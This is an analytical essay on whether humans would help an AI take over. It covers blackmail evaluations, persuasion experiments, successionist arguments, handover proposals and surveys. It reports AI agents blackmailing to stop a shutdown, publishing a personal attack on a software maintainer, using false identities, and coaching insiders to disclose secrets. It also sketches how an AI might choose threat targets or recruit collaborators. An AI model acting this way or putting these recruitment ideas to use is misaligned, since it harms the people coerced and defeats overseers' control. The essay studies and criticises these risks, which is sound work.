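According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completely avoided blackmail in the same test. But a perfect score may be less reassuring than it seems. In the technical account of that work, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that training a model on situations very like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on other measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, hardly ever blackmailed, yet it misbehaved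 far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar settings. Training a model to reason about other people's ethical dilemmas carried over better.

The experiment could not measure how a person responds to a threat from an AI, because Kyle Johnson is fictional and each run ended once the model had acted. The 96% is the rate at which a model made a threat, and it remains unknown how often people give in to such threats.

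Blackmail might not win an AI many lasting helpers. Alex wanted Johnson to cancel a shutdown, which took only one decision. Someone in Johnson's position might well agree out of fear and then remove the threat by confessing to his wife. A takeover would need people like the engineer with the power company's passwords to keep cooperating. Threats also leave evidence. If an AI threatened 50 executives and 20 gave in, the other 30 would have a reason to go to the police and a message to show them.

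Threats would probably work best on people who are afraid to show anyone the message, or who could not expect protection if they did. To find such people, an AI would need to read a lot of private correspondence, and companies give roughly that level of access to agents that manage their email.

An agent has also tried to coerce someone outside a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent had no secret to hold over him, so it tried to make him reverse his decision by publishing an article that attacked him personally.

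Lynch and colleagues ran their own simulations with newer models from six developers and found agents coaching people to disclose confidential information. This is closer to recruitment than blackmail is, since the agent gets what it wants through an insider. But an AI auditor runs these simulations, and the insider, like Kyle Johnson, is fictional.

### How well AI persuades

Persuasion is the only area where researchers have measured real people's responses on a large scale. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Other participants chatted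 with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could subtract any change caused simply by having a pleasant conversation.

The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Ordinary people recruited online moved it by 4.7 points, and the winners of a persuasion tournament among such people moved it by 7.2. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

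The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

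Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more claims, about 37 per conversation against 12 for the slowed version. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Both findings would help a dishonest AI. But it would lose its speed advantage on the telephone or through a human go-between, because nobody can deliver 294 words in under a second that way.

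In the last experiment, which involved real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that used to raise money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

Giving 21 pence to a well-known children's charity is very different from renting servers to an escaped AI. The participants gave up very little of a pound they already had, and almost everybody approves of the cause. An AI persuading someone to become a collaborator would be asking them to act against their interests and usually against their conscience. No participant in the four experiments was asked to do something they thought was wrong, or to do anything for the AI's own benefit.

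The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically most of a year later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had nearly disappeared. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. Fading matters less if an AI can repeat the conversation every week, and someone attached to a chatbot may talk to it daily.

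An AI seeking political cover would, however, want to change people's opinions on policy. It might want a law allowing AI systems to own property, or an end to some inspection regime, and these are the kind of question the participants discussed. In a close vote, a shift of a few points might be enough. The people it persuaded would not be collaborators, though. Getting a few well-placed people to help knowingly is a different task, and perhaps a harder one, because people with access to a data centre have usually been trained in how outsiders try to talk their way in.

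### Saying no

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents under test had used false identities to press a real open-source maintainer to accept their code, and that he had rejected it. This is a single case, but it involved a real person who could have helped an AI and refused under pressure.

Maintainers control what goes into software that other people rely on, so their approval would give an AI a little of the access it would need. Unlike Johnson, they can read the code and reject it because it is bad or unexplained, without knowing who sent it. The Tesla employee was in a similar position, since planting malicious software is wrong whoever is paying. Rules that forbid the act itself protect people who have been deceived about who is asking. Many banks already have a rule like this, requiring two signatures for a large transfer however convincing the caller is.

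Rules of this kind would do less to stop someone who wants to grant the request and has the authority to do so. Small paid tasks and donations show that people will deal with an AI, sometimes knowing that it is one, as anyone holding that $100 sign would know. But no task or experiment has yet tested whether people would knowingly help an AI gain power over others. The convicted spies faced a comparable choice, and some of them spied for money alone, but they were serving other humans. Most of what is known about people who openly served a ruler their neighbours opposed, where there were both rewards and threats, comes from conquered and occupied countries.

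Some people would help an AI without being paid or threatened. Montes spied for Cuba because she thought it was in the right, and a researcher may copy an AI's weights to a server abroad because they think the AI is in the right.

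## What do successionists believe, and how good are their arguments?

A researcher might copy an AI's weights to a server abroad because she thinks a greater mind has a better claim to the future. Published support for this view goes back almost forty years. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would in time outgrow their parents. Later successionists include the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella and Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Successionists disagree about what should happen to living people and which machines deserve to succeed us, but four arguments keep coming up: that AIs are our descendants, that better minds matter more, that preferring humans is a prejudice, and that AI will replace us whatever we do.

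Someone could accept all four arguments and still refuse to help an AI take power. The researcher must also believe that the particular AI she is copying is a fit successor, and the arguments give her very little reason to think so.

### AIs as our descendants

Parents normally want their children to inherit what they have and to grow beyond their control. If AIs are our children in the sense that matters, because we make them and they learn from us, we should want the same for them. Moravec wrote that he was less alarmed than many people because he saw future machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, 2025). Sutton made the same comparison when he asked a Wall Street Journal interviewer whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing (reported by Landymore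 in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*).

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026) that advanced AIs would literally be our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes later, which tend to cause similar things in turn. Genes are only one way this happens. Human evolution has run mostly on culture for hundreds of thousands of years, so people who pick up our behaviour are our descendants even if they have none of our DNA. Hanson accepts that, by this definition, pebbles that you kick into other pebbles have descendants, though the line soon dies out, and so does a novel that influences other novelists. He thinks advanced AIs would be much better descendants than pebbles, since AIs are already inheriting almost everything in our culture that they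 can. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals living alongside them and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones, and Hanson thinks we should see future AIs as descendants.

Even if he is right about the word, that does not by itself give us a reason to care. If I can acquire descendants by kicking a pebble, then being my descendant can't be enough to earn an inheritance. One commenter on the post objected that people are attached to particular human beings and to traits that humans share, and rarely to descendants as such. Another pointed out that stretching a word to cover two cases does not transfer our preferences from one to the other.

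Hanson has an answer to this, because he does not think all descendants deserve equal indulgence. He writes that the ones most worth indulging inherit more of our features, need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He could also point out that adoptive parents and teachers often care deeply about people who inherit their language and way of life but not their genes.

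But our human children are our descendants too. An AI that took control of the future from them against their will would do badly on Hanson's own test, because it would harm other descendants. His argument is a reason to be generous to AIs that live peacefully with people and wary of any that push people aside. Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted AI to inherit it instead would have to use force or trickery.

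### Better minds matter more

Faggella wants AI developers to build what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. He has described such a mind as being above us the way we are above rodents. Sutton told the Wall Street Journal that there is nothing sacred about humans, and that it would be all right for us to go if we really were holding the universe back.

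The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful case in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. It goes roughly like this:

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. We may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, including beings whose lives go much better than ours.
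3. The planet's resources are limited, and what sustains humans cannot also sustain those beings.
4. So we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Suppose the Earth could support either 8 billion people whose lives are worth 50 points each or 80 billion artificial minds whose lives are worth 90. If we add up the points, the second world is worth 18 times as much as the first. Even if we doubled the value of every human life, the second world would still be worth nine times as much.

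The usual objection is that we should not simply add up welfare. Living people have plans and children, and they can be wronged, whereas nobody wrongs a being by never creating it. A defender of Shiller's argument could reply that extinction need not wrong many people if it happens slowly, through smaller and smaller generations. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to compare populations of different sizes, and a successionist can reasonably hold that we should add up welfare.

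But adding up good lives does not obviously favour human extinction. An advanced AI civilisation would presumably not be confined to one planet. If it could use the energy of a thousand stars, leaving the Sun to humans would mean giving up 0.1% of the total. Somebody who wanted as many good lives as possible could therefore support giving artificial minds nearly everything while people keep the Earth. Shiller's third premise makes the choice look starker only because it is limited to one planet.

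Shiller's first two premises also exclude the kind of takeover that would need collaborators. A violent or forced takeover would not come at a comparatively small cost. And beings whose traits we choose are in effect aligned, since they have the minds their makers wanted. A misaligned AI does not, so his argument does not show that we should make way for one.

### The charge of prejudice

At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He wrote that Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they are made of silicon instead of carbon. The public knows Page's view mainly through accounts like this one, so it is hard to say how far he would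 have taken it.

Philosophers who defend animals use "speciesism" for the mistake of counting a creature's pain for less just because it belongs to another species, which they compare to racism. Applied to AI, the argument is that it is wrong to give a being's interests less weight merely because of the group it belongs to, so it is wrong to prefer a human future to an AI future just because it is human.

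If an AI can suffer, the fact that it runs on chips is a poor reason to ignore its suffering. Kulveit, who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, also thinks it unsound to flatly deny that AIs could matter morally, and expects such denials to hold up poorly once AIs start arguing their own case. But giving AIs' interests equal weight doesn't require letting them take over. People who resist a foreign invasion are not usually racists, and they would resist just as hard if the invaders looked like them. Similarly, someone who would oppose conquest by either humans or machines isn't showing prejudice against machines by opposing an AI takeover.

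The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in his essay *The Human Prejudice* and defended loyalty to humans as such. He imagined fair-minded, well-informed aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. We might be unable to fault their reasoning, but he thought the only question left would be which side we were on. A successionist can reply that people have said the same about loyalty to a race or a nation. If there is a difference, it is that someone who sides with humans need not claim that humans are superior. She can say that these are the people she lives among and that nobody has asked them whether they want to be replaced.

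### Replacement as inevitable

Sutton gave one version of this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025. He argued that no single body speaks for humanity or could impose one view of how the world should be run. He also expects researchers to work out how intelligence works and to continue after machines reach the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession is bound to happen, either to AIs or to humans augmented by AI, and that we should prepare for it and not resist it.

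Each step is plausible but uncertain. Governments have sometimes agreed to give up a profitable technology, as in 1987, when they began phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The most intelligent people seldom rule their countries, though a successionist could fairly answer that the gap between an AI and a person might be far wider than the gap between two people. Sutton's conclusion also has no date, and a succession five thousand years away would have little bearing on what we should do now.

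One version of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, starts from physics. In a founding text, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", claims that life arose because matter rearranges itself to capture energy and spread copies of its own structure. He adds that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, and turns it into entropy. One goal of the movement is to help this process along.

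The physics behind the word "exponentially" is Gavin Crooks's result comparing a process with its reverse. If *W* is the work put in, Δ*F* the change in free energy and *kT* the typical thermal energy of a molecule, a run that takes in *W* is exp((*W* − Δ*F*)/*kT*) times as likely as a reversed run that gives *W* back. When *W* exceeds Δ*F* by 10 *kT*, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, which is why a cup breaks much more easily than it mends itself. But the equation alone can't be used to compare a future under AI with a future under people, because that also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each one, and nobody knows that for civilisations.

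Even if the universe did favour whatever produces entropy fastest, that would give us no reason to favour it too. A forest fire produces entropy faster than a library does, but that doesn't make the fire preferable. Not all accelerationists are successionists. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* belongs to the same movement, insists that people are and always will be the masters of technology.

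Someone might still join an AI because they believe it will win anyway. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil have written that our only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. They were writing about automation, not conquest, but a collaborator could say much the same about an AI takeover. This argument fails as a moral defence. If her help makes no difference, she can't claim it did any good, and if it does make a difference, the outcome was not inevitable. She could still join out of self-interest, expecting to be better off on the winning side. Kulveit says we should be suspicious of claims to know the "arc of history", since every genocidal ideology has made them.

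### Would a misaligned AI be a worthy heir?

Even if the four arguments show that some possible AI would be a worthy heir, the researcher copying the weights needs to know whether the AI she is copying is worthy. Kulveit thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the likely forms are good.

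A misaligned AI could still have value, because its makers could be wrong to reject its goals. In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a future in which AIs that don't share our preferences flourish on their own terms, and we could be happy for them anyway. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of humanity getting its act together. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as the good human future. He guessed that unaligned AI might recover about a quarter of the value that humanity would lose by building it, but thought that further reflection could bring the figure down to nothing or up to more than 90%.

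Christiano did not think we should sympathise with every AI. He suspected people expect AIs to have interesting goals because they compare them to children, and he thought companies were an equally accurate comparison. An AI civilisation might spread through the universe making its own kind of art, or it might resemble an automated PepsiCo pursuing its own kind of profit. Unlike AIs, children start with a human brain and grow up among people who love them. Training can leave an AI with goals that nobody intended.

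To be a worthy heir, an AI would have to have experiences that matter, or create beings that do, and it would have to use the future for something good. A conscious AI might meet the first condition and fail the second by filling the galaxy with unconscious machinery because that is all it cares about making, while an unconscious AI might leave behind billions of happy creatures. So even if the researcher could establish that the first AI was conscious, she still wouldn't know what kind of future she was helping to bring about.

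A successionist would need very good odds to justify the risk. If a human future is worth 100, a worthy AI's future 150 and an unworthy AI's future nothing, handing over the world is the better bet only when the chance that the AI is worthy exceeds two in three. She might think a worthy AI's future could be worth 1,000, which would lower the threshold to one in ten. Faggella's comparison with rodents suggests numbers of that kind. But the people who choose such numbers usually want to hand over the world, and those who would lose everything have had no say in them.

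Talking to an AI will not help a successionist much in judging whether it is a worthy successor. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that it is, and that a worthy AI would make a moving plea for its freedom 90% of the time. An unworthy one might do so 80% of the time, because it has read the same books and knows what moves people. The plea should then raise her estimate only to about 22%. What the AI asks her to do may be more informative. If a worthy AI would ask her to deceive her colleagues 10% of the time and an unworthy one 60% of the time, the request should lower her estimate from 20% to 4%. These numbers are invented, but a collaborator is by definition helping an AI gain power over other people, and an AI that respected those people would presumably be less likely to make such a request.

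Kulveit uses the chatbot GPT-4o to make a similar point. Few people would want it to run the future, yet some of its personas have persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. People who become more convinced that an AI deserves power may therefore be responding to its skill at persuasion, without having learned anything about ethics.

A successionist can answer that waiting is not safe either. Humans have started wars and built factory farms, and Davidson's argument that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover would also count against leaving people in charge. Kulveit responds that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before making such a large decision. Humanity could still hand over the future later, but nobody could undo a mistaken handover. Waiting a century would use up only about one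 fifty-millionth of the Sun's remaining five billion years. The main risk of waiting is that some other disaster happens during that century, and that risk would have to be very large to justify trusting an AI that nobody understands.

### Handing over the future deliberately

Some people want AIs to govern for the benefit of humans. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains in *Against Against Handover* (2026) that critics confuse these people with successionists. He uses true successionism to mean AIs taking over and killing people or trampling on their interests, which he thinks is very bad. Those who favour handover put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests well.

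Alexander starts from a liberal view of the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. He argues that if robots collected rubbish more safely than people do, we would let them do it, and he sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently. He then sets out five proposals, from weakest to strongest.

The weakest, "Kemalist AI", is meant to prevent AI-enabled coups. AI soldiers would have to take orders from somebody. If they obeyed the president, the president could seize power, and if they obeyed only joint orders from the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those people could seize power together. Alexander proposes making the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, which he admits is already a form of handover. The name recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. But that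 army more than once removed an elected government in the name of protecting the state, and AI soldiers loyal to democracy would likewise have to decide for themselves when to step in.

In the second proposal, a perfectly aligned AI runs for president against human politicians whom it surpasses in every measurable way. In the third, each citizen trains an AI representative to vote as the citizen would with more knowledge and time, and the citizen can overrule it. On the fifth, "God", *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Alexander as saying that he would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, once we had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Citizens could not dismiss this AI, whereas they could dismiss a bad representative or vote out a bad president, at least while the army still answered to the voters.

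The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads and which produced *AI 2027*, has also published *AI 2040*, a longer scenario that ends in a handover to AI. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which gives researchers ten more years to learn how to make it safe. The philosopher Émile Torres, a severe critic of the plan, describes its ending in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) as people willingly giving all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" AIs.

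Teslo, a writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, heard similar hopes from people in the industry. One man who builds AI at a large laboratory told her that he did not prefer handover but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. She asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under one, and when most of humanity would consent. She also worries that people would no longer be useful to one another.

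Her question about consent matters because consent separates a handover from a takeover. If a laboratory's staff gave control to an AI they judged benevolent without asking anyone else, most humans would lose control of the future against their will. That would be an AI takeover even if the AI turned out to be kind, and the staff would be collaborators. Her question about benevolence is just as serious, because a misaligned AI would have a strong reason to pass its makers' tests. People who sincerely wanted a handover for the good of humanity might therefore unwittingly help an AI with other goals.

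In late 2026 the heads of AI companies joined the dispute. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly opposed that view, and Anthropic disputed the report. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Anthropic's chief executive called the idea that he favoured surrendering human free will to AI "absurd". He argued that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, we should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for it. He wrote that the same applies to government by AI.

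Amodei's argument addresses the right issue in Alexander's because it doesn't depend on AI governing badly. Alexander would probably say that an elected AI president would be perfectly legitimate. That seems fair as long as voters can remove it, but much less so for a godlike AI that they couldn't vote out.

Opposing a handover of control to AI is easier than finding an alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews proposals from people at several laboratories and concludes that none of them has a real plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent systems. Boaz Barak, for example, would use trusted AIs to monitor the others and keep untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world, but he also thinks humans will lose control on the present course. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative is worse than handover except not building superintelligent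 AI at all. If he is right, many people who reject handover in principle could end up helping to bring it about.

### Becoming something else

Other people hope humans will change so much that the future belongs to neither present-day humans nor separate AIs. Humans might merge with machines or upload their minds, which means running a copy of a brain on a computer. Moravec partly shared this hope. In *Mind Children* he imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stays awake.

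Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionism" hides some of the people who want our species to be replaced. The word describes people who want to build autonomous AIs that displace us, as an invasive species displaces the animals of an island. Torres argues that many others in Silicon Valley reject that, but want "posthumans" who are transformed versions of themselves to take over from our species. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and fears that readers who hear only about AI successionists will think the others harmless. Altman, an example of the second group, has said that we must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for digitising.

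Torres distinguishes creating or becoming a new species from replacing humanity with it. Many people say they want only the first. Torres considers this "coexistence view" implausible, arguing that ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes.

Torres's complaint about the word is sound. A person who hopes to leave biology behind is not a successionist in the sense used here, and her plans may go unexamined in a debate about AI successors. But Torres's second claim, that coexistence would fail, assumes that posthumans would discard whatever they had no use for. People do not always treat the old, the severely disabled or mountain gorillas that way, though they have done the gorillas serious harm. Whether powerful beings would tolerate weaker ones depends on what they care about, and since posthumans would start out as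 people, they might at least begin with human attachments.

The distinction also affects who might side with an AI. Someone who hopes to live forever by uploading her mind has a strong reason to fear a misaligned AI, which could destroy her chance of doing so, whereas a successionist might welcome the same AI as an heir. But the AI could offer to upload her, which would be a far larger bribe than money, and she could accept without believing that AIs deserved anything.

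### Musk's "biological bootloader"

In October 2026 Elon Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer by loading its main operating system. Musk had worried about a similar outcome in August 2014, when, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls, he wrote that he hoped we were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence.

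Many readers took the new post as a declaration of successionism. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had thrown his mask on a bonfire, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, said it was terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk meant that we are building a successor species. Torres collects these responses. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) links the post to the Terafab, a Texas chip factory planned by Tesla and SpaceX, whose website says "we" aspire to be a galactic civilisation. The magazine asked xAI, Musk's AI company, whether successionism was company policy and got no immediate reply.

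IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading of the post, describing it as a recasting of Musk's old warning and noting that he still expressed concern about AI safety.

The wording fits either reading. It describes the spread of superintelligence as "a" success, which leaves room for others, and doesn't specify what happens to people afterwards. Even the bootloader metaphor is less grim than it sounds, since a bootloader normally stays on the disk and runs again the next time the machine starts. But a bootloader doesn't control the computer once the operating system has loaded, so the metaphor still suggests that humans would lose control.

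Musk's other remarks make the darker reading more plausible but don't settle it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz judged from a February 2026 interview that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survived, so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Musk has also predicted that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", yet he has backed technology to strengthen the human brain so that people can keep some advantage. He also often says things that he does not mean or later contradicts. Nothing in the post shows that he would help an AI against people now living, and because he owns an AI company, he may well expect the superintelligence that reaches the stars to be his own.

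## How many people favour AI over human control, and would they act on it?

Nobody knows how many successionists there are. No published survey seems to have asked people whether they want AI to rule. Researchers have asked the public whether AIs might be conscious, whether they should have rights and whether anyone should build them, and it is easy to mistake the answers for support for an AI takeover.

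### What the surveys measured

The most relevant surveys come from the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation that studies digital minds. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported the first round of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, from 2021, and two rounds from 2023, with 3,500 respondents in all. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, added a sample of 1,099 American adults from late 2024, chosen to match the census.

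| View | Year | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 2023 | 38% |
| Support a ban on smarter-than-human AI | 2023 | 63% |
| Support a ban on sentient AI | 2023 | 69% |
| Support a ban on sentient AI | 2024 | 66% |
| Sentient AIs already exist | 2024 | 17% |

If the 2024 sample was representative, 17% is about 45 million adults. But people who think a chatbot has feelings may not want it to govern them, and the 38% were considering what an AI would deserve if it could feel. The support for bans suggests that most Americans would rather not have sentient AIs, though people could support a ban because they fear the AIs or because they don't want anyone to make them suffer.

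The margin of error on the 66% is about three points either way, but the choice of respondents matters more. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website researchers use to recruit participants. In that sample, 57% supported the ban and 11% thought sentient AIs already existed. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific respondents had more experience of AI but worried less about its risks and cared less about its welfare. Adjusting for age, income and politics did not reliably explain the differences.

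Even a survey that asked directly about AI rule would be an unreliable measure of support if few people held that view. Suppose one adult in 200 truly wants AI to rule, and 4% of respondents answer carelessly or as a joke, with half of them choosing "yes". About 2.5% of respondents would say yes, but four-fifths of them would not mean it.

AI researchers are a smaller group and easier to reach, but the large surveys of them have not asked whether they favour AI over human control. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but not whether they would find that acceptable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that 5–10% of people in AI development would accept being supplanted. The figure could be right, but it is unreliable because the commenter gave no source.

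### Reports from symposia and parties

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on his idea of a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he would be content, "on the cosmic level", if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and would carry on something of the human spirit.

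The symposium is weak evidence for the reporter's conclusion that this was not a fringe view, because people go to a symposium when its subject interests them. Even there, not everybody agreed with the host, Faggella. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke in favour of keeping AI as a tool. Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him, which suggests Faggella thought his own view was unpopular elsewhere. Only a couple of dozen people went on to the drinks, and some of them did not call themselves successionists. One, a biologist, wanted to merge humans with AI, though he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces a press account of an earlier gathering that Faggella held in a San Francisco mansion, but some of the same people may have attended both.

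In a Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that few people hold successionist beliefs but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo also thought successionism uncommon, although she had overheard people say it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better replaced it. She found support for a handover to a benevolent AI much more common.

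These accounts aren't independent, because journalists keep returning to the same few people, especially Sutton, Page, Faggella and Musk. The essayist quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* first came across such views in a repost of a message from Sutton. Dinner conversations also can't be used to estimate what percentage of people hold these views. Vox and Lanier may nonetheless both be right, since a belief can be rare in the population and still have adherents in several important laboratories.

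### Why builders might come to believe it

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit suggests that such views might spread among people who build AI because they ease a conflict between belief and action. Most of these people know the basic argument that AI could escape human control, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Successionism lets them see themselves as heroes for creating a worthy successor, or at least as blameless because replacement is inevitable.

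Kulveit thinks that ideas spread partly because they relieve such tensions, whether or not they are true. People combine and repeat existing ideas, and the combinations that make them feel better survive. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to the work, and to grow as powerful AI gets nearer. Other feelings add to it, including sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe and the wish to be on the winning side.

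AI builders can feel better about their work without embracing successionism. They can tell themselves that the risk is small, that careful people should build AI before reckless people do, or that they must work at the frontier to make it safe. Kulveit mentions all three justifications and expects successionism to be less common. That seems plausible, because the other justifications don't require builders to accept the end of their own families.

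He offers no data, and the hypothesis could explain almost anything that builders believe. It might also explain what their critics believe, since they can see themselves as heroes if AI is about to destroy the world. The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true, and he deliberately sets that question aside.

Other explanations fit the same anecdotes. People who already hold successionist views may look for jobs in AI. Some of the people who cheerfully accept extinction at a party may be showing off to friends who admire shocking statements. An interview that Qureshi summarises describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, while founders win admiration with slogans about replacing all human labour.

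Researchers could test these explanations. If successionism relieves guilt, it should be most common among builders who think the danger is great but stay in their jobs, because those who think the danger is negligible have little guilt to relieve. Surveying people when they join a laboratory and again three years later would show whether they arrived with the belief or adopted it there. Researchers could also compare laboratory staff with similar engineers in other industries. If 6% of one group and 2% of the other held the view, the study would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The laboratories employ enough people for this, but staff would have to trust that their answers were anonymous.

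### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The users who campaigned to save GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chatbot models, are much easier to count. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, about six months after restoring it.

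Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT had about 190 million daily users in 2025, so that would be roughly 190,000 people. Far fewer took part in the campaign to keep the model. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Wu collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A petition to bring GPT-4o back had 21,900 signatures, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026).

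Many campaigners were grieving. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% demanded rights, compared with 15% of other posts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company could avoid some of the anger by letting people choose.

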